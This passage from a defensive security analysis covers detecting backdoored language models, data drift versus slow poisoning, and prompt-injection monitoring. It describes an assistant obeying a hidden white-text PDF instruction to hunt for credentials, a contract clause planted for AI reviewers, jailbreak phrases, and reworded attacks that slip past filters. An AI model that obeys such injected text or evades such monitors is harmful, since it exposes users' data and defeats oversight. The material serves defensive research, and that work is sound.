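1. *Make the model leak.* The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, trigger included.
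2. *Find repeated fragments.* It groups the outputs and keeps strings that recur.
3. *Score the fragments.* It puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt (attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of a text influences the others). It also makes the output more predictable and quite different from the usual answer.
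4. *Test the best ten.* It flags the model if any of them changes the output enough, for example by at least doubling the rate of insecure code.

The test covered 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean models. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that made the model write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models. This is a strong result, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In a public repository where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, if a scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models, only about 8% of the models it flags will have a backdoor.

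The final step also needs a measure of bad output, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built measures for only two behaviors. They say the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to it, and that output would not have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting rather than Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that a topic leaks less readily than a fixed string.

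In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test set of about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters each. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behavior. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added the real trigger to the candidates. A defender wouldn't have a list known to contain the trigger, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases.

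Three methods that used optimization to search for a trigger never found one, but they did find strings that jailbroke the model in general, which a careless analyst could mistake for the trigger. Hughes and colleagues consider unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks a useful warning in itself, since poisoning often causes it. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

The newest method looks for triggers without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model and measures how strongly the changes affect each token. Every fine-tune amplifies some tokens, so the method subtracts the amplification that is normal for a handful of clean fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger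 in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models.

Khilar then attacked the method by adding a penalty for high scores on the test to the attacker's training. The method failed on both designs at every penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked every time. A defender therefore has some reason to keep a scanner's details private or to use several scanners.

Customers who reach a model only through an API have fewer ways to detect backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt and watches for signs of a backdoor. The method flagged five of six backdoored models, and its 92% precision means that an alert deserves attention. However, its true-positive rate was only 19%, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

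### The undetectability theorem

Better scanners won't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Its example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change a few minor digits in any application so that the model approves the loan.

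They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. They prove two main results, for testers with different access:

- *The tester can only send queries.* The proof assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and it applies to any model. The attacker adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input. Without the key, a tester can't find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ.
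- *The tester has the weights, the architecture and the training data.* The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. It covers Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random. The attacker follows the training procedure faithfully but draws the random numbers from a special distribution that looks normal to anyone without the key. Showing the tester those numbers doesn't help.

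The theorem rules out an efficient scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor an untrusted supplier might plant, so a clean scan can't prove that such a supplier's model is safe, even if scanners improve. Khilar cites later proofs for some image models and deeper networks, so the theorem's restriction to one hidden layer is less reassuring than it was in 2022.

Scanning remains useful because the theorem applies to skilled attackers who control training, and many attackers have neither the skill nor the control. Someone who plants comments on websites, for example, can't choose the developer's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. The models in Microsoft's test had ordinary backdoors, and the scanner found most of them.

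*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the difference. If the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, training has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with an equal number of labeled examples could run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule in this way if it is too hard for that defender to learn.

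Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one position in a sequence of numbers, the attackers' models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all the positions cryptographically, both sides did no better than chance. However, the defender needs examples of working triggers, which might come from an earlier incident but are unavailable for a backdoor that has never fired.

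Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defenses against an untrusted supplier that don't depend on detecting the backdoor. The customer can provide the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and this approach doesn't work well if the customer is also paying for the supplier's expertise. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. A little extra training is an unreliable defense, because an attacker can build a network that further training doesn't alter.

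### Catching the backdoor as it fires

A backdoor is useless to the attacker until the trigger reaches the model. If the application logs full inputs, the log will usually contain the trigger, so monitoring doesn't require guessing it in advance.

Suppose the résumé screener scores 100,000 résumés, and the 12 that contain the same odd phrase all score in the top 1%. A rule could flag rare phrases shared by high-scoring résumés, and an analyst could then delete the phrase and score the résumés again. If the scores drop sharply and the phrase has no bearing on the job, a backdoor is a good explanation. If the phrase is the name of a rare professional license, the high scores may be correct. The rule works only when several résumés contain the trigger, so it would miss an attacker who submits just one.

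*BackFlush* describes monitors that look for another possible sign, abnormally high confidence in a model's output, since a trigger often forces one particular response. A model is also very confident when it recites a famous poem or a standard contract clause, so this check would raise many false alarms by itself. It also works better on backdoors that produce a fixed response than on those with open-ended outputs, such as insecure code.

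Whoever runs the model can also monitor its internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use this activity to detect when a backdoor is about to fire. In controlled tests they scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random triggered case above a random normal one. Some worked without any example of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers knew the triggers. These are the most promising results for monitoring deployed models, but an AUROC doesn't give the number of false alarms in a million daily requests. An attacker who knows the classifier might also train the backdoor to evade it.

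Rules about rare strings have a more basic weakness, because a trigger needn't be a string or even rare. Hughes and colleagues made models that turned negative whenever the conversation was about a particular famous person. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers backdoors that need one phrase in the operator's system prompt and another in the user's message. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers spread across a whole conversation, and one that is activated by fine-tuning the model. A rule applied to one message at a time would miss all of these.

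Checks on the model's actions avoid this difficulty, because the email agent's list of permitted recipients works the same way whether the trigger was a phrase, a topic or a date. An ordinary code scanner can likewise inspect the code a model writes, whatever the trigger. ATLAS is more useful earlier, at intake and training. NIST's goals help with the résumé screener, which does nothing forbidden when it recommends the wrong candidate. To catch that, the company has to decide what a corrupted hiring decision would look like and check a sample of the model's recommendations by hand.

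## Drift: attack, fault or ordinary change

Staff who check a sample of the résumé screener's recommendations by hand may find that the model has got worse without finding out why. An attacker may have poisoned it, the job market may have changed, or a colleague may have upgraded a software library. "Drift" covers all of these. It often appears beside backdoors and prompt injection on lists of things to detect, but it fits badly there because it is a change that may have any cause, not a type of attack.

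### Drift in the two taxonomies

NIST's index has no class for drift because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary. If someone causes drift on purpose, the attack already has a class, usually data poisoning (.013) or targeted poisoning (.024).

ATLAS appears to have no technique named drift either. Three entries in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) come close:

| Technique | What the attacker does | Maturity |
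|---|---|---|
| Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Feeds the model inputs that degrade its performance, so that people lose confidence in it over time | Realized |
| Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) | Corrupts part of a data set, so that users trust it less and waste effort on corrections | Demonstrated |
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Tampers with training examples, labels, user feedback or data collection to change the model's behavior | Realized |

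Both "erode" entries require an adversary, although their names sound like drift. An analyst who attached AML.T0031 to every fall in accuracy would report ordinary changes, such as seasonal ones, as attacks. The entries also offer little help with detection. D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defensive techniques, connects attacks to defenses through the digital objects that both involve, such as files. So far, MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* and *Erode Dataset Integrity*, the D3FEND pages for these techniques, list no such objects.

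NIST's draft *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) mentions drift under CM-04, impact analyses. NIST warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a predictive model's behavior and may introduce bias or drift. It therefore advises organizations to extend their impact analysis to machine-learning frameworks, libraries, containers and the data pipeline. In this entry, drift is a side effect of the organization's own maintenance, which seems right. But NIST assigns the entry attack number .022, evasion, and evasion leaves the model unchanged. Software that took its labels from that field would record a faulty library upgrade as an evasion attack.

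### What can drift

Take the maintenance model from NIST's overlay. Let x be a set of sensor readings, y the correct answer (whether the machine really needs repair) and P_t the probabilities at time t. The probability of seeing a particular x together with a particular y is

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x),

where P_t(y | x) is the probability of y given x. Either factor can change, and so can the model:

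- *Data drift:* P_t(x) changes. The factory takes on more orders and runs its machines harder, so high vibration readings become more common. A given reading still means what it did before.
- *Concept drift:* P_t(y | x) changes. The factory switches to a better lubricant, and a vibration level that used to precede a breakdown is now harmless.
- *Drift in the model's behavior:* the model's answer to the same x changes, although the machines and the meaning of the readings have not. A supplier has updated the model, for example.

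Terminology varies between authors. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) uses "concept drift" for both a change in P_t(x) alone, which it calls virtual drift, and a change in P_t(y | x), which it calls real drift.

Data drift is the easiest kind to detect, because the monitor needs only the inputs. Concept drift can make the model's decisions wrong without changing the distribution of the inputs, as *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out. To detect it, the company needs correct answers to compare with the model's, and for the maintenance model these arrive only when a mechanic opens the machine.

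A change in a hosted model poses a different problem. Under CM-04, an organization analyzes the impact of changes it knows about, but a customer who uses a model through an API may first learn of an update when the answers look different. Tests on the inputs won't detect the update, so the customer has to compare outputs with a stored reference, as in the tests on hosted models described earlier, and even then a mismatch won't reveal its cause.

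### How a slow change gets past an alarm

A common test for data drift is the population stability index (PSI). The monitor sorts inputs into categories and compares each category's current share, a, with its share in a baseline, b:

PSI = sum over all categories of (a − b) × ln(a ÷ b).

The index is zero if the shares are identical, and every category whose share has changed adds to it. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the index reaches 0.1.

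Suppose 50% of the maintenance model's vibration readings are low, 30% medium and 20% high in the baseline, and the shares then move to 40%, 30% and 30%. The low readings contribute (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022, the medium ones nothing, and the high ones (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041. The total is about 0.063, which is too low to raise an alarm, even though high readings are now 1.5 times as common as before.

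The same change could also take five weeks, with two percentage points moving from low to high each week. Korycki and Krawczyk call this pattern incremental drift, as opposed to a sudden jump. Many teams renew the baseline regularly so that the monitor stays current as the business changes. If this team renews it every week, the monitor only compares each week with the week before. The table continues the drift for two more weeks.

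| Week | Low / medium / high | PSI, baseline renewed weekly | PSI, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 / 30 / 22 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 46 / 30 / 24 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 44 / 30 / 26 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 42 / 30 / 28 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 38 / 30 / 32 | 0.002 | 0.089 |
| 7 | 36 / 30 / 34 | 0.002 | 0.120 |

With a fixed baseline, the index reaches the full 0.063 in week 5 and passes the alarm level in week 7. With the renewed baseline, the weekly index would not exceed 0.015, far below the alarm level, even if the drift went on for 24 weeks and low readings fell from 50% to 2%.

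Lowering the alarm level doesn't fix the problem with the renewed baseline. With three categories and 1,000 readings a week, random variation alone produces an average index of about 0.004, which is more than the drift adds in any of these weeks.

An attacker who wants the factory's machines to break down could exploit this by feeding in slightly higher readings each week, along with reports that the machines needed no repair. Each retraining would teach the model to tolerate a bit more vibration. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 about this kind of gradual attack on a learner that keeps retraining. If the attacker falsifies only the repair reports, the readings stay as they were, so the PSI is zero against any baseline.

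A fixed baseline, however, keeps triggering alarms after a legitimate change, such as the busier order book, until somebody replaces it. A reasonable compromise is to keep both baselines and replace the fixed one only after a person has investigated and approved the change. That person then has to decide whether the change was natural.

### Fast means attack, slow means drift?

The best-known official advice on this question is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It treats maliciously modified (poisoned) data and data drift as separate risks with separate remedies. It describes drift as natural and expected, and advises operators to monitor inputs and outputs, compare the distributions of training and test data, and retrain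 regularly on recent data. Against poisoning, it recommends anomaly detection, cleaning the data before each training run and tracking where the data came from.

It matters which diagnosis is right, because the remedy for drift can complete a poisoning attack. If the higher vibration readings are fake, retraining on recent data is exactly what the attacker needs. NSA partly guards against this by asking for verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. (Another of its suggestions, adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, has aged badly: Clarke and colleagues found that extra clean data can activate a backdoor.)

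NSA suggests that gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. But some of NSA's own examples of drift count against this rule of thumb. One is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometers overnight. Another is a company merger, after which employees' new patterns of access may look like a security threat. Slow poisoning is also an exception, because it is an attack that causes gradual change.

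Base rates are a further problem. Suppose, generously, that 80% of attacks cause an abrupt change and only 20% of natural drift does. If 2% of all drift alarms come from attacks, then

share of abrupt alarms that are attacks = (0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 7.5%.

In this example, an abrupt change has a less than 10% chance of being an attack, compared with 0.5% for a gradual change, so it deserves a quicker look. The rule of treating abrupt changes as attacks would be right more often than not only if they were at least 49 times as common among attacks as among natural drift. NSA gives no data on this.

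### Experiments on deliberate drift

Korycki and Krawczyk argued in 2020 that existing drift detectors could not tell real drift from drift faked by an attacker, because they only measure how much two sets of data differ. They describe two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts separate corrupted examples, which cause no false alarm but make it harder for the model to adapt to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a believable new pattern, so the detector reports drift and the model adapts to a change that never happened.

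Their detector is a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct recent data, and raises an alarm when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To resist poisoning, it limits how much extreme examples can influence its training and switches off inputs that resemble noise. They compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, with 1 million to 9.6 million examples each. To simulate instance-based attacks, they gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label. To simulate concept-based attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each.

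The new detector came first on every stream under both attacks. Averaged over the 12 streams, its robustness score was 0.82 for instance-based attacks and 0.75 for concept-based ones, against 0.66 and 0.46 for the best standard detector. (The published formula defines the score as a loss, but the tables treat higher as better, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the values.)

This is good evidence that a detector can be made harder to fool, but much weaker evidence that it can recognize an attack. The scores are based on the accuracy of the classifier behind each detector, not on how often the detector correctly identified an attack or mistook an honest change for one. The method also assumes that an attacker's examples are usually a small part of the stream and may come in bursts, while examples of real drift become more and more common. That assumption fails for an attacker who poisons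 the repair reports a little more every week.

More recent work has looked at what ordinary drift alarms do during an attack. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, trained five kinds of continuously learning classifier on network traffic from the Internet of Things (physical devices connected to the internet), and flipped the labels of some or all of the training examples. They then counted the alarms from several drift detectors. The most sensitive was EDDM, which tracks the distance between one error and the next. Two of the classifiers gave very different results:

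| Classifier | Labels flipped | Accuracy | EDDM alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | None | 89.8% | 0 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 40% | 19.1% | 15 |
| Leveraging Bagging | All | 5.8% | 10 |
| Hoeffding tree | None | 94.2% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree | 40% | 94.2% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree | All | 5.8% | 10 |

EDDM raised no alarms on clean data with Leveraging Bagging, so its alarms there would have been an excellent warning. With the Hoeffding tree, they would have been useless or misleading, because there were more of them on clean data than on data in which every label was false. This is probably because EDDM responds to changes in the pattern of errors. A model that is wrong about nearly everything makes errors at a steady rate, so the detector can stop raising alarms when the damage is greatest.

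The tree's results need some caution because it may have learned very little. Its accuracy and precision on clean data are what a model would score by always predicting the most common label. Still, a security team can't assume that its own model will behave like Leveraging Bagging, and would have to poison a copy to find out.

Other research tries to classify drift by its cause. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, simulated changes in different parts of the process that generates the data, such as outside influences, the mechanisms linking the variables, or the process that determines the correct answer. Drifts with different causes left different patterns in the data and in the model's predictions. These patterns could help an analyst work out what changed in the factory, but they would not by themselves show whether anyone intended the change, since a false repair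 report and a new lubricant both alter the apparent link between vibration and breakdowns.

### Checking the source instead of the size

A company can often learn more from the source of a change than from its shape. If high vibration readings have become more common, the team can calculate the index separately for each sensor and each account that submits data. A rise across all machines fits a busier factory, which the team can check against the order book, but a rise from only one account needs another explanation. This comparison works only if the company recorded the source of each reading when it arrived.

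Checking whether concept drift is real requires a second set of answers to compare with the usual reports. The company could have mechanics it trusts inspect 50 randomly chosen machines a month and keep their findings out of the normal reporting channel. If the usual reports and the inspections both show that high vibration has become harmless, the relationship between vibration and failure has probably changed. If only the usual reports show it, something is wrong with the reports, though the cause could be carelessness rather than sabotage. Fifty inspections will miss a small effect, and they cost money. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that an attacker can exploit this cost by supplying examples that look new enough to use up the experts' time.

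With external data, a hash sometimes removes the need to determine intent. Some public data sets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the content at its addresses. The NSA estimates that poisoning one such data set, COYO-700M, can cost as little as $60. If the curators published a hash of each item, users can discard any item that no longer matches, whether or not the change was malicious. Pages collected by a crawler have no approved original for comparison, and honest edits to a web page can be any size, so a large edit doesn't indicate an attack.

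### Should a security monitor include drift?

One answer is that drift shouldn't be an attack category because it is a symptom, just as fever is a symptom rather than an infectious disease. Both taxonomies in effect take this position. An alert labeled "drift" also doesn't give an analyst a suspect, a technique or a first step, and most such alerts will have causes other than attacks, such as changes in lubricant or order books. Counting a drift test as coverage of data poisoning would overstate what a monitor can detect, because the test misses slow poisoning when the baseline is renewed, as well as false labels on ordinary inputs.

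Another view is that a monitor should track drift because the same signal can reveal both faults and attacks. A maintenance model that has stopped predicting breakdowns is dangerous whatever the reason, and SP 800-53 covers human error as well as hostile attacks. If the two are separated too early and drift alarms go only to the data science team, that team will normally retrain the model, and the security team may never hear about the alarm. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies malware detection systems that retrain on the samples flagged as drifting, some of which an attacker may have supplied.

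These answers conflict less than they seem to, because one is about labels and the other is about measurements. A monitor can record drift without calling it an attack, then add the label .013 or AML.T0020 once someone finds tampering. It is still disputed whether security analysts should see the alarms, and low precision alone doesn't settle the question. Six models that each raise one drift alarm a week produce 312 a year, and if two of those are attacks, precision is 0.6%. But 312 alarms a year is less than one a day, which a small team could manage if each takes half an hour.

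The useful evidence would be how many poisoning attacks only a drift test catches. Neither Korycki and Krawczyk nor Nwokoye and colleagues measured this, since they didn't compare drift detectors with rules about where data came from. A company could measure it by staging poisoning attacks at several speeds on a copy of its own pipeline, with its source checks and trusted inspections running. It could also review a year of real drift alarms and record the cause of each. If the drift test catches staged attacks that the other checks miss, the alarms should go to security analysts. If the other checks catch everything the drift test does, and sooner, the data science team can handle the alarms, provided it checks the source of new data before retraining.

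## Prompt injection: do rules catch new attacks

A prompt injection has to put the attacker's instructions where a model will read them, usually in ordinary language. A rule can search for those instructions, which makes prompt injection look easier to detect than a backdoor or slow drift. But an instruction can be worded in any number of ways, and the rule's author has seen only a few. Several studies from 2026 measured how much this affects detection.

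### Two logs of the same attack

Crone gives the example of an employee who uploads an outside vendor's PDF to a workspace where Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has tools that reach the employer's internal systems. Claude obeys an instruction hidden in the PDF in 4-point white type, which tells it to look for credentials, such as passwords, and report what it finds.

Expel distinguishes two kinds of record for such a system. The activity log (Expel calls it the control plane) covers who logged in, who changed a setting and who ran what. The content log (the content plane) adds the text of prompts and the details of tool calls. If the employee had asked for a summary of the vendor's prices, the two logs might look like this:

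| Event | Activity log | Content log adds |
|---|---|---|
| The employee uploads the PDF | Account, time, file name | The text of the PDF, including the white type |
| The employee asks for a summary | Account, time | The wording of the request |
| The assistant searches internal files | Name of the tool, time | The search terms, such as "password" |
| The assistant replies | Time | The reply, with any credentials in it |

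The activity log looks normal, since employees upload files and assistants run searches all day. The content log shows the attack because it records both the instruction and the search. It may also contain the stolen credentials, so the company has to protect this log as carefully as the systems it covers.

With a content log, each of the three kinds of monitor could raise an alert:

- A monitor built around the attacker's goal would look for the harm, here a loss of privacy. It could alert on text in the reply that resembles a password or an access key. An analyst could then label the attack .015, indirect prompt injection, in NIST's index. This alert comes only after the assistant has found something.
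- A monitor built around the attacker's steps would look for the instruction in the PDF and for the search. Expel's detection combines the two. It looks for instruction-like text that the user never typed, followed by a tool call unrelated to the user's request.
- A monitor built around the known-good state would alert because this assistant doesn't normally search for passwords when it summarizes a price list. A list of permitted email recipients wouldn't help, because the reply presumably goes to the employee.

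Only a rule that checks the PDF's text can raise an alert before the search runs. Crone reports Expel's coverage of 13 ATLAS tactics but gives no detection rate for the company's rule, so evidence on how well such rules work has to come from other sources.

### Turning simulated attacks into rules

Many security teams test their defenses with breach-and-attack simulation, in which software runs harmless copies of known attacks against a system and lists the ones that get through. Someone then has to write a detection rule for each. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) automates this step with a library of 23 rule templates.

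Eight of the templates are indexed by ATT&CK numbers and the other 15 by categories from the OWASP Top 10. OWASP is a community organization that publishes lists of the ten most serious security risks for particular kinds of software, including web applications and applications built on language models. In the language-model list, LLM01 is prompt injection, LLM02 is disclosure of sensitive information and LLM06 is excessive agency, meaning an agent can do more than it should. These risk categories are broad and give a rule author even less idea of what to look for in a log than ATLAS techniques do.

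The system works as follows:

1. The simulator fires a probe, a stored attack with a permanent identifier.
2. If the probe gets through, the simulator records a finding with the probe's OWASP category.
3. A short program looks up the template for that category and fills in the details of the finding.
4. The result is a Sigma rule with a link back to the finding, so an analyst can trace an alert to the attack that prompted the rule.

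The third step doesn't use a language model, so the same finding always produces the same rule apart from the date. A team can review the rules, compare versions and assign each one an owner, as it would with program code. This is an advantage over asking a chatbot to write the rules, because a chatbot may write different rules for the same finding.

Maiorano sent 17 probes to a deliberately vulnerable chatbot and 23 to a deliberately vulnerable web shop. Eight succeeded against each, and all 16 findings produced a rule. The design guaranteed this, because every probe category had a template. As Maiorano points out, useless templates would have achieved the same coverage.

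### What the rules caught

The first template for LLM01 listed phrases typical of jailbreaks, such as "DAN mode" (from a well-known prompt that tells the model to "do anything now"), "developer mode" and "grandmother". Maiorano tested rules from this template on 50 unfamiliar prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the rules detected none of them.

Maiorano then added 19 terms for harmful subjects and two patterns that pair a verb with a harmful object. In shortened form, the new template looks like this:

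```yaml
keywords: [DAN mode, developer mode, grandmother]
intent_terms: [identity theft, phishing, malware, fraud]
intent_re|re: '\b(write|create|develop)\b.*\b(malware|exploit|bomb)\b'
condition: keywords or intent_terms or intent_re
```

The third line matches text in which one of the verbs comes before one of the objects, and `\b` marks a word boundary. The table gives the results for both versions. The test harness was a simple program that searched log lines for the rules' terms, and the SIEM was OpenSearch, an open-source search system.

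| Rules | Where they ran | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Test harness | AdvBench | 0 of 50 |
| Revised | Test harness | AdvBench | 30 of 50 |
| Revised | SIEM | AdvBench | 15 of 50 |
| Revised | SIEM | HarmBench, a second collection of harmful requests | 7 of 50 |
| Revised | SIEM | Harmless prompts | 2 of 26 |

The rise from 0 to 30 is weak evidence that the rules catch new attacks, because Maiorano revised the template in response to the AdvBench failure and then tested it on the same 50 prompts. HarmBench is the fairer test, and the rules caught 14% there. They also flagged about 8% of the harmless prompts, and with samples this small, the difference could be due to chance.

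The fall from 30 to 15 came from how the SIEM matched text. Unlike the harness, it was case-sensitive. It also doesn't support the `\b` marker, so Maiorano had to remove it. This broke all eight web rules. They raised no false alarms on 50 harmless web requests only because they no longer matched anything. All eight would still count on a coverage chart.

Three LLM01 rules ran in the SIEM, and their hits on AdvBench total 45. Only 15 prompts triggered any rule, so each of the three must have fired on all 15. Three independent rules that each catch 30% of prompts would together catch about 66%, but these three together caught no more than any one of them would have caught alone.

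### A harmful request is not an injection

AdvBench and HarmBench are a poor test of prompt injection. Their prompts are plain requests for something harmful, such as a guide to identity theft. They don't tell the model to ignore its instructions, and they aren't hidden in documents. The instruction in Crone's PDF, by contrast, is a request for an ordinary file search that would be harmless if an administrator had typed it.

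OWASP's LLM01 category covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks, which makes the difference between them easier to miss. ATLAS has a separate technique for each, and NIST gives indirect injection its own identifier. A plain request for malware isn't even a jailbreak, because it contains no trick for getting past the model's restrictions.

Maiorano's results therefore don't show whether rules catch new prompt injections. The original rules searched for jailbreak phrases and correctly found none, so their score of zero doesn't prove that they miss injections. The revised rules catch some harmful requests, but they might still miss injections. None of the terms in the shortened template above would match an instruction to search for credentials.

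The library's labels also seem to mix two editions of the OWASP list. Most follow the 2025 edition, but training-data poisoning is under LLM03 and denial of service is under LLM04, as in the 2023 edition. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) lists the 2025 categories, where LLM03 is the supply chain and LLM04 is data and model poisoning. A finding about poisoned data with the 2025 label, LLM04, would therefore produce a denial-of-service rule about exhausted computing resources. No probe used either template, so the mistake doesn't affect the results.

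Some of the ATT&CK tags also look wrong. The templates for prompt injection cite T1190.001 and T1190.002, but ATT&CK's 2025 releases had no sub-techniques under T1190, so they probably don't exist. The program builds a link to MITRE's website from each number, and an analyst who followed one of these links would find no page. The template for excessive agency cites T1059.013, whose parent technique covers attackers who run commands through a command interpreter. That is a poor match for a chatbot that reveals its list of tools. Wrong tags don't change which events a rule matches, but they make the labels less useful to the analyst.

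### A million prompts

Suppose again that a system receives a million prompts and 100 of them are attacks. With the SIEM results for AdvBench and the harmless prompts, the revised rules would give:

- true alerts: 100 × 30% = 30
- false alerts: 999,900 × 7.7% ≈ 77,000

Fewer than one alert in 2,500 would be real. At the HarmBench detection rate, the number of real alerts would fall to 14, while the number of false alerts would stay the same.

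The 7.7% probably overstates the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, because Maiorano deliberately chose harmless prompts that resemble attacks, including security training and journalism. In an earlier trial, a request to discuss the history of computer viruses set off an alarm. But even at a rate of 0.1%, there would be 1,000 false alerts for 30 real ones. For half the alerts to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.003%. To show with 95% confidence that a rule's rate is that low, a tester would need about 100,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm, far more than the 26 in this test.

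A team can tolerate more false alarms from a first filter that only triggers a second, automatic check. But each false alarm requires an extra check, as *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out.

### Text rules against injected text

Maiorano's companion study is more relevant to the question because its probes include jailbreaks and attempts to extract a system prompt. Maiorano tested a filter that refuses any request matching one of eight text patterns. He ran 60 attacks against it, then had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each one five times without its telltale words. The filter blocked 6 of the 60 originals (10%) and 5 of the 300 reworded versions (about 2%).

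These totals include types of attack the filter wasn't designed to stop. For the two types it did target, the share blocked fell from 21% (6 of 28) to 4% (5 of 140). The test design partly explains this drop, since the rewording model was told to avoid the words the filter looks for. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 versions by hand to see whether they were still attacks. But the rewording took no skill and used no feedback from the filter, so any attacker with a chatbot could do it.

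Three other studies tested text patterns on actual injections. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) planted instructions in legal contracts to mislead an AI reviewer. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used a broad mix of injections and harmless prompts. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) compared hand-written patterns with a trained model.

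| Study | Text rules | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimann and colleagues | 5 patterns | 22% | 2 of 1,193 contracts |
| Shire and Kim | Keywords and patterns for four kinds of attack | 3.5% | Almost none on ordinary prompts, 23% on harmless prompts about security |
| *The Mirror Design Pattern* | 75 patterns | 14% | Under 1% of alerts |

All three sets of rules raised few false alarms on ordinary text but missed most attacks. At the rates that Heimann and colleagues measured, a million documents with 100 attacks would produce 22 true alerts and about 1,700 false ones. Reviewing those would still be a lot of work for an analyst, but far less than reviewing 77,000. A company whose staff discuss attacks as part of their job would get many more false alarms, because the false alarm rate for prompts about security was 23%.

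Heimann and colleagues took their five patterns from the published vocabulary for OWASP's LLM01. The patterns recognized two of the nine planted instructions (22%), presumably the two that tell the reader to ignore all previous instructions. They missed one that reads like a normal clause, in which the parties agree that any AI system reviewing the contract will record that the contract promises no particular level of service. A dishonest business partner would be much more likely to write an instruction like this one, though documented cases in real contracts are rare so far.

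A different text rule would work on Crone's PDF. Heimann and colleagues regard tiny or background-colored type as a problem for document-processing software. That software could compare the text it extracts from a file with what a person would see on the page, and raise an alert if they differ, regardless of how the instruction is worded. Such a rule would also flag many scanned documents, which often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and it would miss a visible instruction.

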